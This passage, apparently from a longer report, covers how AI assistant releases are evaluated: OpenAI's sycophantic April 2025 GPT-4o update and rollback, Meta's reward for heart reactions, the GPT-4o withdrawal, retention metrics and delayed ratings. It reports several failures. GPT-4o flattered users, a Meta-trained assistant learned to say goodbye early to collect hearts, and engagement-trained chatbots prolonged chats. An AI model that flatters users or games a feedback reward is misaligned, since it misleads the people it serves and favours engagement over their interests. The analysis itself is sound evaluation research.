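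Chen and colleagues tested this method, which they call re-anchoring, on the 18 models. For each model, they estimated the monthly change in standards from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that change from its results. The average monthly rise shrank from 1.40 points to 0.19. Three models still showed a significant rise and one a significant fall, so re-anchoring removed most but not all of the shared change.

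A company would have to plan for this, because vendors withdraw old models and Arena retires them from battles. It could keep an old version of its own assistant running for a small random share of comparisons. For a stricter test, it could save a set of questions with their answers and show the same set to new groups of users every few months.

Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the original figure alongside the adjusted one. The adjusted figure shows whether the product has changed, but users judge the product by their current expectations. An assistant that has stayed the same for a year could have an adjusted change of zero and still lose customers who now need more from it.

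## Testing a new version on live users

When an AI company replaces its assistant with a new version, even users who were content with the old one usually get the new one. The company first tests the new version in stages, from fixed questions to a trial with real users. OpenAI described its stages in unusual detail after it had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

### How the April 2025 update was built

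OpenAI's engineers usually test many small changes to training separately and then combine the promising ones. The changes combined for April included better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. Each change, including the extra thumbs reward, had looked beneficial by itself.

Two training changes that are harmless separately can together favour flattery. Suppose an answer that corrects the user scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.3 on the thumbs signal, while one that flatters the user scores 0.6 and 0.9. If training adds the thumbs score at a weight of 0.2, the correction still scores higher, by 0.86 to 0.78. If training instead halves the weight of the main signal and leaves out the thumbs score, the correction also scores higher, by 0.4 to 0.3. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.48 to 0.46. An evaluator therefore has to test the combined model,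 even if each change has passed its own test.

### From offline tests to rollback

**Offline tests** score a model's answers to stored prompts on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. They don't measure what happens after an answer. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI created many candidate versions of the April update and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

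**Expert trial use** is next in OpenAI's list. Experienced staff talk to the model and judge whether it seems helpful and respectful, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". They can notice a habit that emerges over a long conversation, but they don't live with the model's advice for months.

A small A/B test then compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. It covers only the trial period, and neither OpenAI nor the New York Times reporters say how long that was. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the responses of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The industry defends such return visits as evidence of usefulness.

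The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. The accounts differ on how specific the warning was, but in both, OpenAI had a warning before the launch.

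In deciding whether to launch the new version, OpenAI weighed good test results and a favourable response from users against the unease of a few experts. It launched because of the users' response, and later described this as "the wrong call". It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, at a time when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

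OpenAI monitored the new version for two days before acting. Users complained immediately about ChatGPT's absurd praise. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that users don't see, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

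People in the trial had liked the same model. Its flattery may have become irritating only with repetition, or the complaints may have come from a vocal minority whose views barely affected the average. The published accounts don't show which explanation is right.

The rollback also restored a version with the same fault. OpenAI went back to GG, the late-March update, to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. An A/B test against the current version can miss this kind of gradual drift. If three updates in a row each make an assistant slightly more flattering, every test after the first compares the new version with one that is already more flattering than the original.

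In June 2026, 42 attorneys general demanded records from OpenAI on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Eight states sued the company in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI set out to increase engagement and dependency. No court has ruled on these allegations.

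### Training on the same choices that the test counts

OpenAI had trained on users' quick reactions before it introduced the thumbs reward. The Wall Street Journal's December 2025 article on the code red, which Low reproduces, describes a method OpenAI called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of their choices.

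People who worked on the model told the Journal that early versions trained heavily this way showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. But when OpenAI put one on the arena anonymously, it did far better than expected. GPT-4o also raised the number of daily users by what one of these people called a "'wow' bump". OpenAI kept using the signals for later updates, though some staff warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

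LUPO also weakens the release test. If a company both trains and tests a model on side-by-side choices, a win shows that the model has learned what people choose but adds little evidence that they chose well, because training has already taught the model to exploit the mistakes voters make. The company needs at least one measure that it hasn't used in training. Daily return was a partly separate check on HH, but people may return to a flattering assistant for the same reason they vote for it.

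OpenAI told the Journal that it has since adjusted its training so that user feedback doesn't have too much influence. The code red memo nevertheless called for better use of the same signals, and Altman believed that the company had dealt with their worst effects.

### What happened when Meta trained for hearts

Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that isolates the effect of such a reward. It used "Love" reactions, the hearts that people can attach to messages from Meta's AI assistant. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict how likely an answer was to get a heart. They then trained three versions of an assistant that differed only in the weight given to this prediction alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

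They randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The helpfulness and safety figures in the table come from separate offline tests.

| | No Love reward | Moderate | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted Love reactions | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love reactions from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
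| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages, and it came with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score. The 9.7% gain is less certain than it looks. It was only modestly significant, and the researchers calculated its margin of error as if every prompt came from a different person. People who send many prompts tend to behave consistently, so the true margin is wider.

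People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. So the version with the strongest setting learned to say goodbye to users who weren't leaving. In one exchange, it answered several unclear messages in a row with farewells. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

HH, by contrast, tried to keep people talking. A reviewer who looked only for prolonged conversations would have missed Meta's problem. Checking the length of answers would not have helped either, since it changed by at most 2%. Han and colleagues found the goodbyes by reading conversations, which they say doesn't scale.

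They had chosen hearts partly because hearts were linked to retention. A person whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active on days 8 to 14. But people who are fond of a chatbot may both leave hearts and come back, so training a model to collect hearts won't necessarily keep more users. The live test didn't settle this, because it compared reactions rather than retention.

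The study also gives some support for careful use of quick feedback. Across ten earlier models, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. A company could use this prediction to spot an unpopular version before releasing it. Han and colleagues recommend combining it with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because alone it mainly captures a positive tone. Their reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

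### Taking GPT-4o away

OpenAI's next large release, GPT-5, affected existing users more directly. On 7 August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, and most users lost access to the old model at once. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* calls the result the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history. Within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had "screwed some things up in the rollout". The company had assumed that nearly everyone would welcome a better model.

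An average can hide the people for whom that assumption is wrong. Suppose 97 of 100 users each gain 1 unit of lasting benefit from a new version, and the other 3, who had built their work around the old one, each lose 40. If everyone votes for the version better for them, the new one wins 97% of the votes even though total benefit falls by 23 units. To detect such losses, a release test would have to measure results separately for people who use the assistant in unusual or demanding ways.

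*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from the nine days around the change. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other tasks, such as a creative business built around its style, and about 27% described being attached to it as a companion. Lai also found that people who felt the company had taken away their choice tended to frame their protest as a matter of users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what the protesters objected to, but not how many users agreed.

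OpenAI handled the final withdrawal differently, giving about two weeks' notice on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that subscribers had wanted time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said it had since improved the personality of newer models and given users more control over tone. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

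That percentage probably understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users. If it refers to ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users, it represents 900,000 people, equal to nearly 2% of the 50 million consumer subscribers. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, notes that from September 2025 ChatGPT could switch from the model a user had selected to another in the middle of a sensitive conversation. Later usage figures for GPT-4o therefore partly describe other models.

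Wu, who analysed 61,846 posts, argues that a newer model doesn't necessarily replace the old one for people who have learned to work with the old one. That is a good reason to treat their complaints as evidence. But wanting to keep a model doesn't prove that they benefited from it, and some people who loved GPT-4o may have loved it for its flattery.

In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and an AI judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. The models' average empathy scores were almost the same, between 8.73 and 8.83. GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o on recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but lower on the safety of its advice (9.28 against 9.70). In a conversation with a self-harming child, GPT-4o scored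 3.6 for recognising the crisis in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini's score never fell below 7.8.

Despite these results, the difference users reported may have been real. GPT-5-mini is a smaller relative of the GPT-5 model that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and an AI judge may not detect what makes a familiar companion feel cold. The results do show that a much-loved model can still fail the people who most need it to detect a problem. To find out whether GPT-4o had served its admirers better, OpenAI would have had to compare how they fared with each model over several weeks.

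### Telling a passing reaction from a lasting one

People also react to change itself. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, define a novelty effect as interest in something new that fades with time. In the opposite pattern, a primacy effect, use grows as people get used to a change. This can happen when people dislike an update at first and later settle into it.

Sadeghi and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, describe a test on the company's news page, msn.com. The new version replaced a button for the Outlook.com website with one that opened a mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28% and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%. But the increase in clicks on the button shrank rapidly from day to day. The researchers think people kept clicking because they expected the old website, then learned that the button had changed. In a two-day test, this confusion would have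 been counted as a success. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying users.

An evaluator can detect such an effect by plotting the difference between the two versions against each user's days of exposure. Calendar dates are less useful because on the tenth day of a test, some people are seeing the new version for the first time. If the line falls towards zero, novelty is a likely cause. If it starts below zero and climbs, people are probably getting used to the change.

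Sadeghi and colleagues warn that people with many days of exposure are usually the most loyal users, so the line on this plot may move because the group has changed. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2018) describes a simpler problem encountered at LinkedIn. If people respond differently at weekends, a test that starts on a Saturday can look as if it has a novelty effect. A test should therefore cover whole weeks.

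Splitting users by tenure, the time since they joined, helps separate a reaction to change from a reaction to the product, because new users never knew the old version and can't miss it. The table gives invented results for four new versions. Each figure is the difference, in percentage points, in the share of users who come back the next day.

| Established users, first three days | Established users, fourth week | New users throughout | Likely explanation |
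|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 0 | 0 | Novelty |
| −4 | +1 | +1 | Dislike of change that passes |
| −4 | −4 | +1 | Lasting loss for established users |
| +2 | +2 | +2 | Lasting preference for the new version |

A company that tested only new users, or stopped after three days, would confuse the second version with the third. It would either abandon a change that people were about to accept or dismiss a real loss as grumbling.

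Results can also appear to recover because dissatisfied users have left. Suppose 80 established users rate a new version 4 out of 5 and 20 rate it 1, for an average of 3.4. If those 20 leave, the average rises to 4.0 although nobody has changed their mind. For return rates, the evaluator can keep everyone from the first day in the calculation and count those who left as not returning. For ratings, the evaluator has to contact the people who left and ask them to rate the new version.

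A more reliable method is to introduce the new version to two random groups at different times. Chen and colleagues at LinkedIn suggest giving it to one group, waiting until the effect settles, and then giving it to the other. Google used a similar comparison for search advertising, according to Unofficial Google Data Science's *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015). Both groups then use the same version on the same days, so the difference between them comes from experience with it:

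effect of experience = result for the early group − result for the late group

If people give a thumbs-up to 12% of answers in their first week with the new version and 9% in their fifth, novelty accounted for about 3 percentage points of the early approval.

It is uncertain whether any of this would have exposed HH. If people tire of flattery, HH's advantage in daily return would have shrunk within weeks. If flattery creates a habit, the advantage would have lasted and HH would have fallen in the bottom row of the table, because the plots measure only whether a preference lasts and not whether it is good for the user.

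### Rules that would have stopped HH

The surest rule would have been a sycophancy test with a fixed pass mark. The mark has to be fixed because GG was already sycophantic, so a rule that only compared HH with GG could have let through any version that was slightly less flattering. If the mark required a model to remain right on 80% of questions after a user argued for the wrong answer, the ordinary assistant in Naveed and Fain's experiment would have failed, and the "objective" version, which people liked least, would have passed. A company with this rule therefore has to accept lower ratings, at least until it finds a model that can disagree more pleasantly. The rule also works only for faults that someone has thought to test.

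A veto for expert testers would cover some of the others, and would have stopped HH if the Model Behavior team had used it. OpenAI promised something close to this after the rollback, saying it would block launches over behaviour such as hallucination, deception or personality based on "qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good.

Giving testers a veto delays some updates and leads to some wrong decisions. If a company plans five major updates a year, its testers wrongly object to two, and each objection adds three weeks of checks, users wait a total of six extra weeks for improvements. Testers may also object to a style simply because they are used to the old one. The company can limit this by asking them to name the behaviour they dislike and then measuring it. With HH, it could have counted flattering replies. But a veto has little effect if executives override it when a rival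 is ahead.

Releasing in stages exposes fewer people to a bad version, though it might not have stopped HH. OpenAI went from a small trial to all its users in about two days. If it had paused for two weeks at 1% of its 500 million weekly users, 5 million people would have had the flattering model during that time instead of everyone. But the people in the A/B test had liked HH, and a larger group could have liked it too. A pause helps only if the company uses it to look for new evidence, such as falling approval among long-standing users or complaints from people who acted on bad advice.

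OpenAI also promised to tell users about small changes. Its *Model Release Notes* for 22 January 2026, for example, record that it made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational. Such notices take very little effort and help people recognise that the assistant has changed, but they would not have delayed the April update.

The August withdrawal calls for a different rule, such as a guaranteed period in which existing users can go back to the old version. Research that Lai reviews suggests people adapt better to changes they can opt into. During that period, the company has to keep paying to run and maintain the old model, and its staff have less time for the one most people use. If the old model is worse at noticing when someone is in danger, users who stay with it remain exposed to that risk.

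## Reading retention figures

Retention gives people more time to judge an assistant than a vote or a thumbs rating does. The amount of extra time depends on the interval measured, and a version that keeps more people for three days may keep fewer for thirty.

Retention on day *k* is the share of a cohort who use the product on the *k*th day after joining:

retention on day *k* = members of the cohort who use the product on day *k* ÷ everyone in the cohort

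If 10,000 people start using an assistant and 1,442 of them use it thirty days later, its day-30 retention is 14.4%. The other 8,558 may still use it on other days. If all 10,000 used it once a week, about 1,430 would use it on an average day. Day-30 retention of 14% could therefore mean that most people had abandoned the product or that everyone still used it weekly. To tell which, an evaluator can also count how many of the 10,000 used it at any time in the fifth week.

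In an A/B test, a company can divide the new version's retention by the old version's on the same day. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Blending Is All You Need*, call the result the retention ratio. They describe it with a curve that amounts to

retention ratio on day *k* = *a* × *k*^*b*,

where *a* is the ratio on the first day and *b* is the rate at which it changes. If *b* is negative, the new version is losing people faster than the old one. The curve becomes a straight line when both axes have logarithmic scales, so a company can estimate *a* and *b* by fitting a line to the daily results.

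### A lead that lasts six days

Suppose *a* is 1.20, *b* is −0.10, and 40% of the old version's users return on day 1, after which the share falls in proportion to *k*^−0.30. The table shows how many of the 10,000 people who joined each version use it on a given day.

| Day | Old version | New version | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 4,800 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 2,877 | 3,093 | 1.075 |
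| 6 | 2,337 | 2,344 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 1,812 | 1,670 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 1,442 | 1,231 | 0.85 |

On day 3, the new version's retention is 7.5% higher than the old one's. The two are level by about day 6, and on day 30 the new version's retention is 15% lower. A company that ended the test after three days would release the version that keeps fewer people for a month.

Running the test for longer doesn't help if the company adds up all the days of use. Over the first 14 days, people with the new version use the assistant on a total of about 34,400 days, compared with 33,500 for the old version. The total is still higher for the new version because of its strong first week, although by then 8% fewer people are using it each day. The company needs to look at the latest days separately, or at the slope of the line.

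The comparison also needs enough people. With 10,000 in each group, the gap on day 30 is much too large to be due to chance. With 1,000 in each group, 123 people would return to the new version and 144 to the old one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Chai Research trains for return visits

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. It published an early and frank account of training for engagement in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wanted to label replies without paying anyone to rate them. One of their methods counted a reply as engaging only if the user answered it. They trained a reward model on labels like these, from a collection of 50 million partial conversations. The chatbot then drafted several replies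 to each message, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest.

Conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30%. The retention figure is a relative increase, so a 30% rise would take day-30 retention from 10% to 13%. The company measured retention by splitting new users into groups of at least 10,000 and following them for thirty days. Irvine and colleagues describe retention as a difficult and expensive measure because each group has to keep the same chatbot for the whole period.

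To save time, the researchers first compared conversation lengths over about twelve hours. A reward model went on to the thirty-day test only if it beat the previous best on length. A chatbot that people talked to briefly but kept using for months would have failed at the first stage. A company that says it chooses by retention may therefore be choosing mostly by the quick measure it uses to decide which versions to test for retention.

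The labels also had a side effect that the paper doesn't discuss. When a user says goodnight and the chatbot says goodnight back, the conversation ends, so the method marks the chatbot's reply as unengaging. A reward model trained on these labels may therefore give a higher score to a reply that asks one more question. Meta's assistant, which learned to collect hearts, did the opposite and said goodbye too soon. Both side effects came from what people tend to do at the end of a conversation.

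Chai's researchers thought a social chatbot should be entertaining, and the time people choose to spend with it is a fairly good measure of that. But they didn't measure whether anyone was less lonely or slept worse, so the result shows only that a company can increase return visits by training a chatbot for them.

The 2024 paper used thirty-day trials to compare Chai's models with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Lu and colleagues picked one of three small models at random to write each reply, and found that this blend kept more users than GPT-3.5 while using a small fraction of the computing. They also found that the retention curves for the blend and Vicuna, one of the three models, were converging. Vicuna had much lower retention at first but then lost people more slowly. The researchers thought it would need an extended period to catch up, so even a thirty-day test can end too early to show which product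 keeps more people in the long run.

### What card payments show

Chai's trials lasted a month. Some of the best public evidence on retention over a year or more comes from card payments. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses American credit and debit card records covering 174 million consumers and 114 billion transactions between January 2021 and April 2026. In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid for at least one product from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, which makes Grok; 2.4% paid OpenAI and 0.5% paid Anthropic. Nearly all paying customers had plans costing $30 a month or less.

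Between 20% and 45% of customers were still paying a year later, depending on the company. Faisal's *Harvard Study* (2026) and 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026) report each company's figure.

| Share still paying after | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 77% | about 65% | about 65% |
| 3 months | 65% | about 50% | about 50% |
| 6 months | 55% | about 40% | about 40% |
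| 12 months | about 45% | about 30% | about 33% |

Google had the lowest retention of the four. 凤凰网 reports it as 25% after a year, but the lowest figure in the paper's summary is 20%.

About 70% of Netflix and Spotify customers stay for a year, according to both reports. The gap is large, but people want films and music all year round, while someone may need a writing assistant only until they finish a dissertation. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) also mentions a median of 91% for business software. That figure measures the revenue software companies keep from business customers, so it's a poor comparison for a student paying $20 a month.

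Faisal also reports the study's estimate that a 10% price increase would cut demand by 46%, based on a model of how people choose between services. If it is roughly right, almost half of the customers who pay $20 would switch or stop rather than pay $22, so a great many paying customers are marginal in the sense used in the marginal-user argument.

Customers who leave one AI company over $2 may still get a lot from AI. Egan and colleagues found that people care much less about which company they use than about having AI at all, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated a high average value for access to AI tools in general. Even someone who values the tools at less than the price of a subscription, as their median user did, could cancel a $20 plan, carry on with a free version and still benefit.

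Card records miss some customers. Nordqvist (2026) notes in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* that the main analysis covers 82 million consumers, because the researchers kept only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions. The analysis leaves out free users and business accounts. Faisal adds that the records may not capture subscriptions bought through Apple's or Google's app stores. A customer who switched from paying by card to paying through an app store could appear to have cancelled, so true retention may be somewhat higher than the records show.

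PNC, an American bank, interprets its data more positively. CBS News reports that PNC found AI subscriptions are "getting stickier" and last seven months on average, which the bank takes as a sign that many users find continuing value in them. The two sets of figures may not conflict. The retention curve reported for OpenAI implies that the average customer would pay for about seven of the first twelve months, even though more than half would leave by the end of the year. The average length of subscriptions so far also tends to rise as a young service gets older, since nobody can have subscribed for longer than it has existed.

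### Why retention curves flatten

OpenAI lost 23% of its new customers in the first month. Based on the figures in the table, it then lost about 8% of the remainder in each of the next two months, 5% a month until the sixth month, and 3% a month after that. The falling rate could mean that people come to like the product more as they use it.

The same curve can appear when nobody's opinion changes. Suppose 65 of 100 new subscribers have steady work for the assistant and cancel at a rate of 3% a month. The other 35 are curious or have one small job to do, and they cancel at 60% a month. The number of subscribers falls to 77 after one month, 62 after three, 54 after six and 45 after a year, which is very close to OpenAI's reported figures. The curve flattens because the people who were always likely to leave have gone, even though each remaining subscriber is as likely to cancel in month eleven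 as in month one.

Average ratings can also rise because customers leave, as in an A/B test. A company might find that customers of more than a year rate its assistant 4.3 out of 5, while those in their first month rate it 3.6. If it kept the early ratings, it can check how the long-standing customers rated the assistant in their own first month. If they gave it 4.3 then too, the assistant hasn't become more useful to them, and the company has lost the people who liked it less. If they gave it 3.6, either the assistant has improved or they have learned to get more out of it.

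*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users of seven assistants in late 2025. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had come to it from a competitor. The paper attributes this gap to habit and to ChatGPT having been the default choice. But some of the people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it had probably stopped using it. Respondents reported 49 moves to Claude, Gemini, Grok or Mistral, and 40 of those were from ChatGPT. The survey asked for ratings only of assistants that people had used in the past six months, so the gap could have arisen because some dissatisfied former users didn't rate ChatGPT.

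In one survey, people who finished the questionnaire were far more likely to use AI every day than those who gave up partway through (81.4% against 28.7%). Most of the 388 respondents came from technology forums and professional networks, so the results describe keen users. A company that emails a long questionnaire to its customers will also hear mainly from enthusiasts.

### One customer, several services

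In the same survey, 82.4% of the 170 people who gave complete answers used at least two assistants, and more than half used three or more. One company's retention figures can't show how these people move between assistants. Suppose a translator pays for ChatGPT from January to April, for Claude from May to August, and for ChatGPT again from September. Both companies record a cancellation, although she has paid for AI every month. If another translator pays for both all year but does nearly all his work in Claude by the summer, OpenAI still counts him as retained.

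Lisa quotes a lawyer, Jonathan Gropper, who compares people with several subscriptions to a mechanic with more than one type of screwdriver. The card data only partly support him. Paying for several services was common, but it became less so as each company's models became more capable. A customer who cancels Claude because ChatGPT can now also do what she used Claude for may be better served than before, but her cancellation still lowers Anthropic's retention.

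The card data also show more switching when companies release major models. 凤凰网 reports that the share of people switching to OpenAI or Anthropic from another company, or renewing, rose by about 25% in the month one of them released a stronger model, and by 23% in the month after. According to Faisal, Anthropic's share of paying consumers tripled between January and April 2026, after the release of Claude 4.6. This gives companies good reason to move staff from small repairs to the next big release. Existing customers get the new model too, so the move wouldn't necessarily hurt them, but a customer whose main complaint is that the assistant loses her files may wait a long time for a fix.

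*Demand for LLMs* (2025), by Boston University economist Andrey Fradkin, examines how usage moved between models around three releases between January and April 2025. It uses records from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models through one connection. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, while use of rival companies' models showed no obvious change. After Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, none of the comparable models lost use, so the new model seems to have added to total use.

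A retention figure depends on whether it tracks users of a single model or of all a company's models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, people who moved to it from Claude 3.5 Sonnet were lost as users of the older model but retained as users of Anthropic's models. Neither count measures whether the newer model did their work better.

Fradkin also found that use of a new model jumps at its release and takes a few weeks to settle, so first-week use is a poor guide to how many people will keep using it. Some of that early use is probably people trying the model out. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), the share of firms using several models rose over time, but most firms still did most of their work with one. The researchers think this fits experimentation better than lasting reliance on several models.

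OpenRouter's records count text rather than people, and much of that text comes from programming tools and role-play apps, so we may learn little from them about someone who uses ChatGPT to plan meals. In these records, Fradkin saw models with distinct strengths that kept their users, while Egan and colleagues saw services becoming more alike in the card data. The conclusions may differ because developers and consumers want different things, or because the card data run a year later, by which time the leading models had become more similar.

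### Growth and departures

New subscribers can hide departures, just as new users can in a count of active users. Suppose a million people subscribe in January, and another 1.5 million join later and are still paying at the end of the year. If 45% of the January group stay, the company finishes with 1.95 million subscribers. If only 20% stay, it finishes with 1.7 million. The total grows by at least 70% either way, so a chart of total subscribers wouldn't show that in the second case four in five of the January group had left.

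New releases can have this effect across the whole market. Charles River Associates' *Three Bets on AIs Future* (2026) examined worldwide data on seven assistants' mobile apps from May 2023 to December 2025, and found that major launches tended to bring in new users more than they took users from rivals. While that continues, a company can replace disappointed users with people who have never tried an assistant. This becomes harder once most people who want an assistant have one.

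Growth can also make a company's retention look worse than it is. Many companies publish or watch a single monthly cancellation rate for all their subscribers. Suppose that 23% of subscribers in their first month cancel, and 3% of everyone else. If half of all subscribers are new, the overall rate is 13%. If sign-ups slow until only a tenth are new, the rate falls to 5%. A manager might credit a recent update for the improvement, when only the share of newcomers has changed. Following each month's cohort separately avoids this mistake, because it compares people at the same stage.

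### Why people stay and why they leave

Even an accurate retention curve shows only that people came back or paid. They may stay because the assistant helps them, because they are used to it or dependent on it, or because their past conversations are saved there. People who leave may have had poor service, finished what they were doing or found something better. Confirming each of these reasons takes different evidence.

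| Reason | What the company's records show | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Stays because it helps | Regular use and payment | Better results than similar people get without it |
| Stays out of habit or forgetfulness | Payment continues, perhaps with little use | Cancellations jump when customers have to renew actively |
| Stays because of stored history | Many saved projects and conversations | More people leave when they can take their history with them |
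| Stays because of dependence | Frequent use, often over long sessions | The person wants to use it less and doesn't manage to |
| Leaves after poor service | Repeated requests and corrections, then silence | The person describes the failure when asked |
| Leaves with the task finished | Use stops around a deadline | The person got the result and returns for the next task |
| Leaves for a better rival | Use drops after a rival's release | Payments to the rival begin soon afterwards |

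The evidence on forgetfulness is unusually good. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used records from a large payment card network to see what happens when a customer's card expires or is replaced for another reason. A subscription normally renews by itself, but a customer with a new card has to decide whether to continue. Cancellations from the ten services they studied were much higher in the months when cards were replaced, so many customers had been paying for something they didn't want enough to sign up for again.

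An AI company could make the same comparison. Suppose 3% of its subscribers cancel in an ordinary month and 8% in a month when their card changes. The extra 5% had been staying through inertia. They may have forgotten about the payment or found cancelling a nuisance. The company could learn more by asking a random group of subscribers to confirm that they want to renew. It has little commercial reason to try this, since it would lose paying customers, but a regulator or an investor might want the results.

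A company could test whether stored history keeps users from leaving by giving a random group a simple way to move their conversations to another assistant. If they leave no more often than other users, their history probably wasn't what kept them. OpenRouter offers a rough version of this test, because developers there can change models with very little work. Fradkin points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still heavily used in early 2025, although it cost $3 per million tokens of input (tokens are the fragments of text that models process), compared with $1.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and scored 60.4% on a well-known coding test, compared with Gemini's 72.9%. The developers may have valued something the test didn't measure, been loyal to a brand, or used coding tools that worked better with Claude.

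Dependence is harder to separate from benefit, because both can lead to frequent use. Asking people whether they would like to use the assistant less helps a little, but only controlled trials can show whether it is causing the problem.

Outside researchers with card records can spot a customer's move to a rival more easily than the companies can, because they see payments to all four companies. They can't see why the customer left or, as Nordqvist notes, how satisfied she was with the answers. A company such as Anthropic can see that a customer's last three requests failed, but not that she opened a ChatGPT account the next day.

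Retention is least reliable as a measure of good service when people leave because they have finished their task. Martin, the bookkeeping student, cancelled three days after his exam, and a better tutor might have let him cancel sooner. In the example at the start of this section, the new version's retention on day 30 was 15% lower than the old version's. Suppose the company contacts everyone who joined and finds that, by day 30, 2,000 of the new version's 10,000 users had finished what they came to do and stopped, compared with 200 of the old version's 10,000. Among users who still had something to do, retention would be 15.4% for the new version (1,231 of 8,000) and 14.7% for the old one (1,442 of 9,800).

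## Measuring benefit after the conversation ends

An AI company can see from its records that someone has stopped using its assistant, but it has to contact that person to learn whether they passed an exam or gave up. It can ask people to rate an answer again after they have acted on it. It can also randomly assign people to different assistants for several weeks and then measure an outcome outside the chat, such as exam marks or loneliness.

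### Asking again once people have acted

To collect a repeat rating, the company asks the person to rate the answer straight away and stores the rating with the question and answer. After a sign that the person has acted, such as a booking or an exam date, the company shows them the original exchange, asks what happened, and asks for a new rating on the same scale.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a browser extension called BITE that follows these steps with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When a conversation concerns one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework, BITE opens a small window where the person rates trust, accuracy and other qualities out of five. The extension then checks the emails the person opens in Gmail. If an email is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation, the person gets a second set of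 questions. Someone who had asked about cheap destinations might get them after opening a booking confirmation.

The matching rule is strict because shared words must make up more than half of all the different words in the two texts combined. An email with 150 different words could never match a conversation with 400, even if every word in the email appeared in the conversation, because the overlap would be only 37.5%. An email is also only weak evidence that someone has acted.

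Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, of which 71 received both sets of ratings, on average 44 hours apart. The table shows how many of the second ratings differed from the first.

| Quality rated | Rose | Fell |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 |

In interviews, participants explained why they had changed their minds. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then heard from one of them that it no longer applied. Another consulted several research papers after discussing a school project, then rated the answer higher.

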